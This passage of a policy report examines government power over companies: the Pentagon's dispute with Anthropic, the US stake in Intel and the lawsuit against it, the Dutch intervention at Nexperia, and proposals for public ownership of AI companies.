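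The agency had to ask because this research would not be covered by the automatic secrecy of nuclear weapons information or by secrecy orders on patent applications. The NSA faced the same difficulty when academic cryptography grew rapidly in the 1970s. In 1981 a committee formed at its request recommended that researchers voluntarily submit their papers to the NSA for review before publication.

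### Soft nationalisation, or a customer and a regulator?

The government did not gain control of Anthropic in 2026. Soft nationalisation would mean that officials could overrule the company about its own model. In the main dispute they tried to do this and failed. Anthropic kept both of its limits, and the Pentagon gave up a product that Hegseth had praised for its "exquisite capabilities" and turned to other suppliers.

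Any large customer can choose its suppliers and insist on its own terms, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon could do both. Keeping Claude out of subcontractors' military work extends the same power, if the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands. Hegseth's order to contractors was different, because a customer can withdraw only its own business. Lin described the measures as a use of sovereign power meant to make a public example of the company. The order was closer to punishment than to nationalisation, and the courts stopped it.

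The case for calling this soft nationalisation rests on the measures taken together. Within ten months the government had tried to dictate how customers could use a model, restricted access to another, set up a channel for seeing new models early and reportedly asked two companies to halt a line of research. The Cairo Review essay predicted similar steps. A company that has seen how the government treated Anthropic may also comply with a request it could legally refuse, which would give officials control without a new law.

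But the measures had different purposes and came from different parts of the government, which did not always pursue the same goals. Two of the four were voluntary. Only the Fable 5 restriction clearly overrode a company's decision about its own product, and it was temporary. The government is therefore better described so far as "a customer and a regulator", although it broke the law as a customer and had no statute written for this kind of regulation.

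The Pentagon could do without Anthropic because other companies sold similar models. When Trump threatened SpaceX's contracts in 2025, the government had no comparable substitute and kept the contracts. If one AI company pulled far ahead of the rest, officials who disliked its terms could not simply switch suppliers, so they would have a much stronger reason to carry out the threat that Hegseth made in February.

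## The US government as a shareholder in Intel

In August 2025, six months before Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the US government demanded and received about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel's shares in exchange for releasing grants it had promised the company but withheld. Far more money was at stake than in the Anthropic dispute.

### What each side gave up

The grants came from the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which set aside $39 billion to close the cost gap between making chips in America and abroad. Intel was the largest recipient. In November 2024 it signed an agreement for up to about $7.9 billion, which the Commerce Department would pay as Intel reached milestones at its factories. It had also won about $3.2 billion under Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military. By the summer of 2025 it had received $2.2 billion.

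Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice that American companies must file after an important event, sets out the new agreement. The government would pay $5.7 billion promptly and the Secure Enclave money as that work went on. Intel would issue 433.3 million shares at an average of $20.47 each. The stock closed at $24.80 on the day of the agreement, so the government got about $10.7 billion worth of shares for $8.9 billion. The stake is usually given as 9.9 percent, which is a percentage of the shares that existed before the deal. Once the new shares were issued, the stake was about 9 percent of the company.

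More than a third of the shares went into escrow and pass to the government as it pays the Secure Enclave money. If the government does not pay all of that money, for whatever reason, it still gets half of the shares still in escrow at no charge.

The government also received warrants to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. It can use them only if Intel's ownership of its foundry business, the part that makes chips, falls below 51 percent within five years. At the share price of late November 2026, the warrants would then be worth about $9 billion. That gain would come at the other shareholders' expense, so the warrants act as a penalty for selling the factories.

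According to Intel, the government has no board seat and no special right to information. It must vote for the board's nominees and proposals, but it can vote as it likes on anything that would break the agreement or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the government. A determined official could read the second exception broadly.

According to Intel's second *Form 8-K* (2025), filed a week later, the government no longer required Intel to reach milestones, follow the grant's workforce rules or hand over part of the cash its projects earned above set thresholds. Intel still could not spend the grants on dividends or share buybacks, and limits on expanding in certain foreign countries stayed in force.

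Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had attacked the CHIPS Act for giving chipmakers subsidies with no return for taxpayers, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Seeks Intel Stake Without Governance Rights, Lutnick Says* (2025). That was not quite true of Intel, whose grant agreement included a profit share until Lutnick's own department cancelled it. LPE Project's *Intel and the New State Capitalism* criticizes the deal for making taxpayers a silent partner and giving up the oversight they already had. The criticism is largely right, because the government could withhold grant money if Intel did not build, but it has promised to vote with management now that it is possibly the company's largest shareholder.

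### The risks Intel disclosed

Intel warned its investors that a court, Congress or a later administration might find the deal unauthorised and void. The Commerce Department can change the terms on its own to comply with new federal laws, and no other agency has promised to support the terms. Intel also said that the deal had diluted existing shareholders' stakes and that having the government as a large shareholder might deter future partners or buyers.

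Other warnings concerned Intel's business abroad, which supplied 76 percent of its revenue in 2024. Foreign governments might apply their subsidy laws to Intel because the United States partly owns it. Governments that had promised Intel grants might ask for shares too, or stop offering grants.

Companies list unlikely risks in such filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the list is not a forecast, but it does show how little Intel thought it could rely on a contract with the government. Reuters' *Intel warns US stake could hurt international sales, future grants* (2025) reports that on the day of the filing, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in a Commerce Department video, "I don't need the grant", and added that he looked forward to having the government as a shareholder.

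### The shareholder's lawsuit

Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, sued the company's directors and the Commerce Department in March 2026. In his *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint*, Paisner (2026) argues that the board, under threat, gave away the stock "for no meaningful consideration." The suit is derivative, meaning that he brought it on Intel's behalf, so any benefit would go to the company.

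Pressure on Intel had built up for months. The administration put the company's remaining grants on hold in March 2025, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation*. On August 7 Trump called for Tan to resign over business ties to China. Tan went to the White House four days later. Trump said afterwards that he had asked for 10 percent of the company at the meeting and that Tan had offered to consider it.

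David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, then told Intel's chief financial officer not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", because the president expected to announce the deal that Friday, according to court papers that became public in November 2026. Shapiro accepted that the board could say no, but added that "rejection will have consequences" he could not predict. Stan (2026) reports these details in *'Rejection will have consequences'*, citing the magazine WIRED. According to Primack (2026), in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*, Shapiro also advised the directors to consider the benefits of "having a friend in this administration", including help with customers.

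According to the minutes, the directors did not find the economic terms first proposed "attractive to the company", but they approved the deal two days later.

Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. This argument has some merit. By the end of June, Intel had claimed only $850 million that it had earned but not yet received, so most of the $5.7 billion still depended on future claims under the old agreement. Getting all of it at once, with no more milestones, was valuable to Intel, and Trump was wrong to boast that he had paid "ZERO" for the shares. But only eight months before, Intel's finance chief had described the original grant as an "ironclad agreement". The full notes of the board's meetings might show how much the directors changed, but they remain sealed at Intel's request.

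Paisner also complains that the directors took control of the government's votes when they could have issued non-voting shares, and that their law firm, Skadden, had promised the administration $100 million of free legal work.

Paisner's argument with the widest consequences is that no law lets the Commerce Department acquire shares in a listed company, which would make the contract void even if Intel had signed it willingly. The Justice Department answers that the CHIPS Act expressly allows the arrangement. Lawfare points out that companies have formally consented to the recent stakes, though perhaps under duress, whereas the steelmakers of 1952 had not. That consent distinguishes the cases, but it cannot give an agency a power that Congress has not granted.

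The Commerce Department moved the case from Delaware's business court to a federal court in April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel's Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026). The docket in Justia's *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026) shows that Intel and the department both asked Judge Richard Andrews in May to dismiss the case. The hearing is on December 10, 2026. If the judge does not dismiss the case, Paisner will still have to prove it. If he wins, Intel could cancel shares now worth about $25 billion, but it might have to argue about the grants again.

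### What the share price can and cannot show

The government's investment has been very profitable on paper. The table includes the value of all 433.3 million shares, including any still in escrow. The peak and late October prices are calculated from the values reported in 金融界's *特朗普政府持股版图横跨40多家公司，投入约300亿美元！* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the Wall Street Journal.

| | Price per share | Value of the stake |
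|---|---|---|
| What the government paid | $20.47 | $8.9 billion |
| Market close, August 22, 2025 | $24.80 | $10.7 billion |
| Peak, 2026 | about $141 | $61 billion |
| Late October 2026 | about $95 | $41 billion |
| November 27, 2026 | $57.40 | $24.9 billion |

In late October 2026 Intel's shares fell 29 percent in one day, their worst day since 1974. Even so, they had almost tripled since the government bought its stake.

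The government's stake is not a good explanation for the rise or fall in Intel's share price, because it stayed about the same size throughout while much else changed. Four days before the government deal, the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to invest $2 billion (Intel, 2025). In September 2025 Nvidia announced a $5 billion investment, and the shares jumped 30 percent, according to Fortune. Investors were also paying more for almost anything connected with AI, and the later fall came during a wider sell-off.

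Such an effect is hard to isolate here with economists' usual method, which takes a stock's return in the days around an announcement and subtracts the return on similar shares. Wccftech's *Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan & President Trump* reports that Intel rose 5.53 percent on the day of the deal, when technology shares in general were rising. But news of the talks had leaked, and the stock had already gained about 25 percent that month, according to The Nightly's *Intel says Trump deal has risks for shareholders, international sales*. Investors were also reacting at the same time to the release of the money, the dilution and the end of the president's campaign against the chief executive. A company might well gain from making peace with a government that was threatening it, and that gain would be very weak evidence about whether governments make good owners.

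### Forty-one companies

By December 1, 2026, the administration had stakes in 41 companies, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The Wall Street Journal had counted 43 deals by late October, which the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, estimated were worth about $30 billion. The holdings include companies in chips, minerals and quantum computing, as well as 35 percent of a company competing for oil business in Venezuela. Ehsan (2026), in *Trump's Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies*, notes that no agency publishes an official list.

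More deals are likely. Trump has talked of buying a stake in Nvidia. In *Trump administration's dealing in companies is on shaky ground* (2026), Laura Taylor-Kale, who ran industrial policy at the Pentagon under Biden, writes that the Pentagon has set up an Economic Defense Unit to arrange up to $200 billion of deals. She welcomes the Intel suit because Congress has done so little to test the legal basis of the government's stakes in companies.

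In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of preferred shares, which rank ahead of ordinary ones, in the rare-earth miner MP Materials (Fortune, 2025). Together with warrants, the shares could give the Pentagon about 15 percent of the company. The Pentagon also guaranteed MP at least $110 a kilogram for ten years for neodymium and praseodymium, metals used in powerful magnets. At a market price of $60, roughly the price at the time, the guarantee costs taxpayers $50 million for every thousand tonnes. If the price rises above $110, the government is due 30 percent of the excess once MP's new magnet factory is running.

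China dominates this market and can push prices low enough to ruin a competitor, so a private lender would have been reluctant to finance MP without such a guarantee. The guarantee is therefore a sensible way to secure supply, but it makes the government's profit on the shares hard to interpret. MP's stock rose by about half on the day of the announcement, and the Pentagon had the right to convert its preferred shares at the old price. Much of that gain came from what investors expected taxpayers to pay MP in other ways.

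The government has used its golden share in U.S. Steel more forcefully than its stake in Intel. In September 2025 the company planned to stop processing steel at Granite City, Illinois, while continuing to pay the plant's roughly 800 workers. Lutnick told the chief executive that Trump would use the golden share to block the plan, and U.S. Steel dropped it within days. That December the company said it would restart a blast furnace there to meet demand, so its managers may have misjudged the market in September. Even so, the government took a decision about one plant away from the people who run the business. It spent nothing to do this, so it has little reason to use the veto sparingly.

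The government can now regulate Intel, fund it, buy its chips and vote its shares. Combining these roles also creates conflicts of interest, as The D&O Diary's *Intel Derivative Suit Tests Governance Implications of Government Equity Stakes* (2026) explains. Directors may give way to officials to stay in favour, then tell shareholders that the money justified the concessions. Future officials may also want different things from the companies in which the government holds stakes. Mueller's *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* (2026) reports that progressives are already considering how a Democratic president could use those stakes for progressive goals.

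### Research on part-owned companies

Most research on state ownership looks at governments selling companies they controlled, which is a different case from buying a tenth of Intel. *The Productivity Effects of Privatization* (Brown, Earle and Telegdy, 2006) covers nearly all the manufacturers that were originally state-owned in four formerly communist countries. It compares each firm's productivity before and after the sale and allows for the possibility that the better firms were sold first. Selling a majority of the shares raised productivity by about 15 percent in Romania, 8 percent in Hungary and 2 percent in Ukraine, and lowered it by 3 percent in Russia. When the buyers were foreign, the gain was 18 to 35 percent. Even when control changes hands, then, the effect of ownership depends heavily on the buyer and the country.

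The older evidence on mixed ownership is discouraging. *Ownership and Performance in Competitive Environments* (Boardman and Vining, 1989) compared the 500 largest industrial companies outside the United States. Companies with both state and private owners were less profitable than private ones and did no better than fully state-owned ones. But only 23 companies were mixed, and data from a single point in time cannot show whether state ownership weakened them or the state bought into companies that were already weak.

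The study closest to Intel's situation is *Leviathan as a Minority Shareholder* (2013), by Inoue, Lazzarini and Musacchio. It tracked 296 listed Brazilian firms from 1995 to 2009, some of which sold minority stakes to the national development bank. The stakes were associated with higher returns on assets, and with more investment at firms that had good projects but could not raise money for them. These benefits were smaller for firms that belonged to larger business groups, and they shrank as Brazil's capital markets improved. Intel raised $7 billion from SoftBank and Nvidia within about a month of the government deal, so it does not closely resemble the firms that gained most.

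Studies differ on whether state ownership lowers a company's borrowing costs. *Does Government Ownership Affect the Cost of Debt?* (Borisova and Megginson, 2011) examined the bonds of fully and partly privatized companies. On average, each percentage point of ownership that the state gave up raised the interest rate by 0.0075 percentage points. At that rate, a 10 percent stake would save a company only about $7.5 million a year on $10 billion of debt. Borisova, Fotak, Holland and Megginson (2015) studied 43 countries between 1991 and 2010 and found that state ownership generally went with higher borrowing costs, except in financial crises. Lenders seem to value the chance of a government rescue during a crisis but otherwise worry about political interference.

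*The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount* (Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson, 2015) examined about a thousand purchases of shares by state investment funds. Share prices rose when the funds bought in, but by less than after comparable private purchases, and the companies' returns and sales growth declined over the next three years. The gap in share price gains was larger when the fund took a seat on the board. This supports the decision to keep the government off Intel's board, at least from the other shareholders' point of view. The lack of a board seat is the feature LPE Project dislikes most, but it probably protects Intel's value.

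### Renault and Deutsche Telekom

Both sides of the argument cite two European companies with large state shareholders. France confiscated the carmaker Renault in 1945 because its founder had worked for the German occupiers. Under state ownership, Renault became one of Europe's largest carmakers, then lost about 12.5 billion francs in 1984 alone. The state began selling shares to the public in 1994 and had cut its holding to 15 percent by the time of its best-known intervention in the company.

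In April 2015 Emmanuel Macron, then economy minister, spent about €1.2 billion to raise the French state's stake in Renault to almost 20 percent. He wanted to win a shareholders' vote on a rule that gives long-term owners, including the state, two votes per share. This alarmed Nissan, Renault's Japanese partner, and in December the state agreed to limit its voting power on most questions. In 2019 Fiat Chrysler withdrew a proposal to merge with Renault after the government asked for more time to win Nissan's support. Fiat Chrysler blamed political conditions in France.

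That is weaker evidence than it looks that a minority stake can cost the other owners a good deal. The shareholding alone cannot have put Fiat Chrysler off, because it went straight on to merge with PSA, the maker of Peugeot, in which a French state bank held about 12 percent. The government's behavior as a shareholder mattered more, and Nissan's doubts may have mattered most.

Germany still owns a little over a quarter of Deutsche Telekom, counting the shares held by its state development bank. Defenders of state shareholding can fairly say that this did not prevent Telekom from controlling T-Mobile US, one of the largest American mobile networks. Small investors who bought shares from the state in June 2000, at more than €60 each, lost most of their money within about two years, but shareholders in private telephone companies suffered in the same crash.

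Critics have better evidence in a 2007 German law that shielded Telekom's new high-speed network from rules that would have opened it to competitors. The European Court of Justice found the law illegal in 2009. Germany might have protected a national champion anyway, but owning shares in Telekom gave it a financial reason to. Intel's worry about foreign sales also has a precedent. When Telekom moved to buy the American mobile company VoiceStream in 2000, Senator Ernest Hollings tried to stop the purchase because the German government owned so much of Telekom.

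### The case for the Intel stake

Supporters of the Intel deal argue that if taxpayers put billions into a company and it recovers, it is fair for them to share the gain. Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist who agrees with Trump on little else, backed the plan on these grounds, according to Slashdot's *Trump Confirms US Is Seeking 10% Stake In Intel*. At the late-November price, the government is about $16 billion ahead, far more than the old cash-sharing clause was likely to bring in soon. It has been free to sell since August 2026, though only through broad public offerings, and the value of its shares has fallen by more than half from the peak.

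ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, objects in *The Trump Administration Should Refrain From Taking Equity in Semiconductor Companies* (2025) that taking shares in exchange for grants defeats the grants' purpose. Congress offered the money to make American factories cheaper, and a company that must give up shares for it no longer gets that help. Intel makes the same point in its filing, saying that its business will no longer benefit from the lower operating costs that grants made possible. The objection is strong for a company deciding where to build its next factory, but weaker for Intel's existing projects, on which the company had already spent at least $7.9 billion.

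The second argument is that chip factories take years to pay off and private investors may not wait. Intel lost about $19 billion in 2024, and no other American company makes the most advanced processors in the United States. Intel never has to repay money raised by selling shares, and the government also gave up its right to reclaim the earlier grants. A government that fears losing its chip supply from Taiwan might accept even a poor financial return. Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations, who tracks the deals, likewise says that officials should not measure the return in dollars alone.

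When the government took its stake in Intel in August 2025, it added no money to what it had already promised. Patient capital secures supply only if the company uses it to build. A month before the deal, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, had announced that the company would slow construction in Ohio. Under the grant agreement, officials could have held back money until the work was done. Their main protection now is the warrants, which make it expensive for Intel to sell its factories but do not require it to finish any.

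## The Dutch intervention at the chipmaker Nexperia

In September 2025, the Dutch government gave itself the right to block or reverse decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen, to keep its technology and production in Europe. The Dutch government bought no shares, but it took more power over Nexperia than Washington had taken over Intel in its deal a month earlier. Most of Nexperia's chips, however, passed through a factory in China. Four weeks after the intervention, Honda stopped a car plant in Mexico because it could not get enough of them.

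### A two-cent part made on two continents

Nexperia grew out of the chip business of the Dutch electronics company Philips. Wingtech, a Chinese electronics group, bought all of Nexperia between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, was also Nexperia's chief executive.

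Nexperia makes transistors, diodes and other basic parts that switch and regulate electric current. It sells more than 110 billion of them a year for about $2 billion, so the average part costs less than two cents. A car can contain hundreds, in systems such as headlights, airbags and anti-lock brakes. Other companies make similar parts, but a carmaker has to test a replacement before fitting it, which can take months.

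Nexperia's European factories, the largest of them in Hamburg, make silicon wafers that each carry thousands of chips. Workers in Asia then cut the wafers up, package the chips and test them. Before the dispute, about 70 percent of shipments came from one plant in Dongguan, in southern China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

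### The ministry's veto and the court's administrator

From 2023, European managers, with support from the Dutch economics ministry, drew up plans to make Nexperia less dependent on China. They wanted an independent supervisory board, a Western shareholder and eventually a stock market listing. Zhang rejected the plans as "unacceptable", according to Dutch News' *US officials had warned about "problematic" Nexperia in June* (2025).

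American export rules made the quarrel urgent. The United States had put Wingtech on its Entity List, so suppliers needed a licence to sell it American technology. On June 12, 2025, American officials warned their Dutch counterparts that Nexperia could lose access to the American market. They said it was "almost certain that the CEO will have to be replaced". On September 29 the United States extended the restrictions to subsidiaries at least half owned by companies on the list, including Nexperia.

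The next day Vincent Karremans, the Dutch economics minister, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. The law firm Loyens & Loeff explains that it lets ministers prepare for an emergency by ordering an owner to preserve certain goods or keep them where they are. Karremans applied it to a whole company, barring Nexperia from changing its assets, intellectual property, operations or staff for up to a year. He could also reverse decisions that might harm the company, its future in Europe or Europe's supply of chips, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025).

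Nexperia's other directors meanwhile went to the Enterprise Chamber, a court in Amsterdam that handles disputes within companies. The court took its first measures on October 1, and within two weeks it had suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with the deciding vote, and put all but one of Nexperia's shares under an administrator. The judges were particularly troubled by an order for $200 million of wafers from another of Zhang's companies when Nexperia needed only about a third of that amount, which they found "bordered on recklessness".

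The government says it had no part in the court's decisions. Its own order worked much like a golden share, since it could block managers' decisions but did not replace the managers. The court's measures changed more about how Nexperia was run because they did replace managers.

### Retaliation and the shortage of chips

On October 4, China's commerce ministry barred Nexperia's Chinese unit and its subcontractors from exporting certain finished parts. The Dutch government did not announce its own order until October 12, when it said that Nexperia's regular production could continue. The Dutch order did allow this, but the Chinese ban kept many of the finished chips from leaving China.

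The company then split between its European and Chinese operations. The Chinese unit told its staff that they could ignore instructions from the Netherlands. In late October the European side stopped sending wafers to the Dongguan plant, saying that the Chinese unit had not paid for them. Even if China lifted its ban, the plant would soon run short of European wafers to package.

Carmakers and their suppliers had to cut production on three continents.

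| Company and place | Date | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, United States and Canada | From October 27, 2025 | Reduced output | The Japan Times (2025) |
| Honda, Celaya, Mexico | From October 28, 2025 | Stopped a plant that had made over 190,000 cars the year before | The Japan Times |
| Bosch, Salzgitter, Germany | November 2025 | 300 to 400 of 1,300 staff on leave or shorter hours | Chiang and Hsiao, in *Nexperia chip disruptions continue to weigh on global automakers* |
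| Bosch, Braga, Portugal | November 2025 | Shorter hours for about 2,500 of 3,300 staff | Tarantas News' *Nexperia chip dispute forces Bosch to scale back EU production* |
| Honda, three plants in China | December 29, 2025, to January 2, 2026 | Closed | Tom's Hardware's *Honda to temporarily shut down factories in China and Japan* |
| Honda, several sites in Japan | January 5 and 6, 2026 | Stopped, then reduced output until January 9 | Tom's Hardware |

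Honda estimated that chip shortages would reduce its operating profit by about 150 billion yen ($1 billion) in the year to March 2026, and its North American sales by about 110,000 cars, according to the trade publication SemiMedia. Honda cut its worldwide sales forecast by 280,000 cars, but Bloomberg's *Honda Cuts Outlook on Global Chip Shortage, Gloomy EV Demand* (2025) attributes part of that cut to weak demand in Asia.

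The first breakthrough was a trade deal between the United States and China that followed a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi in South Korea on October 30. China agreed to let Nexperia's Chinese plants resume exports, and the United States suspended its rule on subsidiaries for a year. Wingtech insisted that any deal to restart exports should also reinstate Zhang, according to Bloomberg's *Nexperia's Chinese Owner Demands Reinstatement of Ousted CEO* (2025), but China began allowing chip exports anyway.

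Dutch officials also held talks with the Chinese authorities, and on November 19 Karremans suspended the order. He called China's steps "a show of goodwill", according to the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act 19 November 2025* (2025). Nexperia still had to tell the ministry about any transfer of equipment or knowledge between its sites.

Some early reports said that the Netherlands had handed the company back, but the court's measures were still in force. Dow Jones corrected this in Calatayud and Kirby's *Netherlands Hands Back Control of Chip Maker Nexperia to Chinese Owner* (2025). China's commerce ministry welcomed the suspension, but the Chinese government and Wingtech also wanted the court's ruling reversed, as Saha (2025) reports in *Wingtech demands reinstated control of Nexperia*.

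Honda's stoppages at the turn of the year came after all three governments had backed down. They had withdrawn their measures within weeks, but they could not make the two halves of Nexperia trade with each other. In February 2026 Honda told investors that it had found a way to prevent another such shortage.

### One company becomes two

On February 11, 2026, the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation and kept its measures in place. It found signs that Zhang had changed Nexperia's strategy without consulting colleagues, ignored agreements with the ministry and curbed the powers of European managers. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* states that the court was not judging whether the minister had been right to intervene.

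In May Wingtech sued Nexperia and its managers in a court in Dongguan, China, seeking 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) and the return of control. In August the court froze about 2.14 billion yuan of Nexperia's assets, along with its stakes in Chinese subsidiaries. Nexperia (2026) replied that the freeze did not affect its daily operations. In early November Nexperia sued Wingtech, its parent company, for damages that it put at $2 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026).

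On November 11 the Enterprise Chamber found that Wingtech's conduct amounted to an "abuse of law" and ordered it to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan and stop obstructing Nexperia's business. Most of the orders carry fines of €5 million per violation or per day, up to €300 million in total, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech said it would appeal and that the ruling had no legal effect in China. It also warned that anyone who helps violate the Chinese court's orders may be liable under Chinese law, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). A manager or business partner with interests in both countries may be unable to obey both courts.

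Each side has been replacing what it lost. The Chinese unit found other sources of wafers. Its head said in Zhang Jie's *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (2026), an article in the state-run China Daily, that by August 2026 the unit was mass-producing chips on 12-inch wafers, less than 11 months after the cut-off. The European side is adding packaging capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and using outside manufacturers. Neither side has shown that its substitutes match the old volume.

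Nexperia's 2025 accounts, published almost eleven months late, treat five Chinese subsidiaries as lost from October 1, 2025. They record one-off losses of $1.18 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). Revenue fell 1 percent, to $2.04 billion, but only the last quarter of the year came after the split.

### Why Dutch control stopped at the border

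The court's administrator formally controlled Nexperia's Dutch parent company, which owned the Chinese subsidiaries and could replace their directors. Dutch courts could decide who voted the parent's shares because its legal seat was in the Netherlands. But the managers and workers in Dongguan were subject to Chinese law, and China controlled what could leave the factory and whose orders the police enforced there. China could therefore retaliate by blocking exports of the parts it held.

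Most of the companies this hurt had no part in the dispute. Honda's plants stopped even though it had no say over who ran Nexperia, and car-producing countries from Germany to Japan had reason to want a quick settlement. The European side had similar leverage over the Dongguan plant because it supplied the plant's wafers. Both sides' leverage was strongest in the first weeks and has weakened as each found substitutes. Neither side used its leverage to win back the part of the company it had lost.

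### The arguments over the intervention

The Dutch government justified the intervention by saying that Zhang had been improperly moving production capacity, money and intellectual property to a foreign company of his own, and that Europe might lose the ability to make these chips. The court's findings on the wafer order and the European managers support part of this, though its investigation had not yet established mismanagement. The factories in Europe are still running, and their technology has not moved to China on Zhang's orders. However, the law was meant to keep goods available in an emergency, and using it helped cause a shortage.

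The court's measures alone might have been enough, since they removed Zhang almost immediately and outlasted the minister's order, but Karremans could not know on September 30 what the judges would do. Even without the order, China might have retaliated against the court ruling, since it kept objecting to the ruling after the order was no longer in effect.

The People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, called the takeover "robbery in legal disguise". Wingtech appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court in November 2025, arguing that the Enterprise Chamber had made its first decisions in a single day without hearing Wingtech's side, according to Just Auto. This is a serious objection to the first measures but a weaker one to the February 2026 ruling, which followed a public hearing.

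Critics also suspect that the Netherlands acted for Washington. Karremans told parliament that no other country had put pressure on him. The minutes of the June meeting make his statement hard to fully accept, and the order came one day after the new American rule. But Dutch officials had been working to reduce Zhang's power since 2023, so the American threat probably affected the timing of the order more than its purpose.

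### What became of Wingtech's investment

Wingtech has received no compensation because, under Dutch law, nobody has taken its property. The court says the shares still belong to Yuching Holding, a Wingtech subsidiary, which has lost only its voting majority for the duration of the case. Investors have treated the loss of control as more than temporary, and by mid-November 2026 Wingtech's shares had fallen more than 70 percent that year. The company lost 623 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026, after a profit of 1.5 billion yuan a year earlier. Its revenue fell 93 percent, partly because it had also sold its phone-assembly business.

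Wingtech's loss of control could become permanent. Wingtech says the court-appointed officials proposed a "Two Circles" structure, in which Wingtech would keep the Chinese companies and outside investors would take a controlling stake in the rest. It called this expropriation. The officials deny trying to expropriate anyone or preparing to sell a majority stake, but they are asking investors whether they would want one. They also argue that restoring Wingtech's control would endanger Nexperia because of export controls in several countries. If outsiders take control, a fair price will be hard to set because the dispute has reduced the value of both halves.

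### What carries over to AI

A frontier AI company also depends on several countries. The most advanced chips come mainly from Taiwan, where factories use Dutch machines, and much of the memory comes from South Korea. The large American AI companies also have staff, customers and data centres abroad. If the US government took over such a company, it would control the headquarters and whatever else was in the United States. Another government could still close its market to the company, take over a data centre or withhold parts. Foreign staff could refuse to work for the new owner, as Nexperia's Chinese managers did.

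A cutoff of AI chips would take effect more slowly. Car plants ran out of Nexperia's parts within weeks because every car they build needs new ones. An AI company could keep running the chips it already had for years, while competitors with better supplies moved ahead.

The larger difference is that model weights can be copied. The Netherlands could not copy the Dongguan plant, but a government that controlled an AI company could copy the weights to computers at home and keep using the model after losing every foreign site. A foreign government that seized a data centre on its territory might also copy any weights stored there before giving the building back. Encryption would make that harder, but a successful copy could not be undone, whereas China could end its ban on Nexperia's exports with a single decision.

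## Proposals for public ownership of AI companies and what they would mean for investors

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to give the American public half of every large AI company in the country. Two weeks later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered the government a 5 percent stake. Under both plans, the shares would come at no cost to the Treasury and at the expense of existing shareholders. Other proposals would turn AI companies into public agencies if they failed, or have officials study nationalisation in case AI became too dangerous to leave in private hands.

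### Sanders's 50 percent

Sanders argues that AI draws on the knowledge of all humanity, so everyone should share the wealth it creates. Thomson Reuters quotes him as saying that he wants to tax the companies' stock, "something that is far more valuable", rather than their profits.

According to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million a year in sales from AI services, AI data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. They would have 90 days to transfer half their equity to a new public fund. Companies that also have other businesses, such as Google and Microsoft, would have the same 90 days to split off their AI operations, and the fund would own half of only those operations. Smaller companies would owe the tax once their AI sales reached the threshold. A company that moved abroad would still owe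 the tax if it was run from the United States or kept most of its shareholders.

Seven commissioners would vote the fund's shares. The president would nominate them from names supplied by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to the same party. They would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, goals that will often conflict. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, says the commissioners would use their votes to block harmful decisions, and quotes the senator as wanting the public to be able to "slow it down". With half the votes, the fund could block a decision but would need another shareholder's support to pass one.

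Sanders's office expects the fund to be worth $7 trillion and to pay out 5 percent of its value each year. That would be $350 billion, or just over $1,000 for every American. AI companies that reinvest their income do not pay dividends on that scale. The fund would therefore have to sell shares, giving up some control each year, or use its votes to demand payouts, which would leave the companies less money for research and data centres.

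The office also says that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if the companies' value fell. That is misleading, because the owner of half the shares takes half of any loss. The public would have paid nothing for the shares, but a loss would still hurt people who had come to rely on the payment. 24/7 Wall St. reported that an index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026. A fall of that size would reduce the fund by $1.75 trillion and cut the payment to about $770.

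Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress. Democrats take over both houses in January 2027, but to enact it they would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house. The bill would also face a challenge in court. It calls the levy an excise tax, and the government does not owe just compensation for a tax, as it does for taking property. The companies would probably argue that the levy is in effect a taking, or else a tax on property, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population.

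### OpenAI's 5 percent

OpenAI has reportedly offered the US government a 5 percent stake, which would be worth $42.6 billion at the $852 billion valuation investors gave the company in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). OpenAI would donate the shares to a public wealth fund, an idea from its April policy paper, and it wants other AI companies to do the same. Tom's Hardware noted that Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign of joining.

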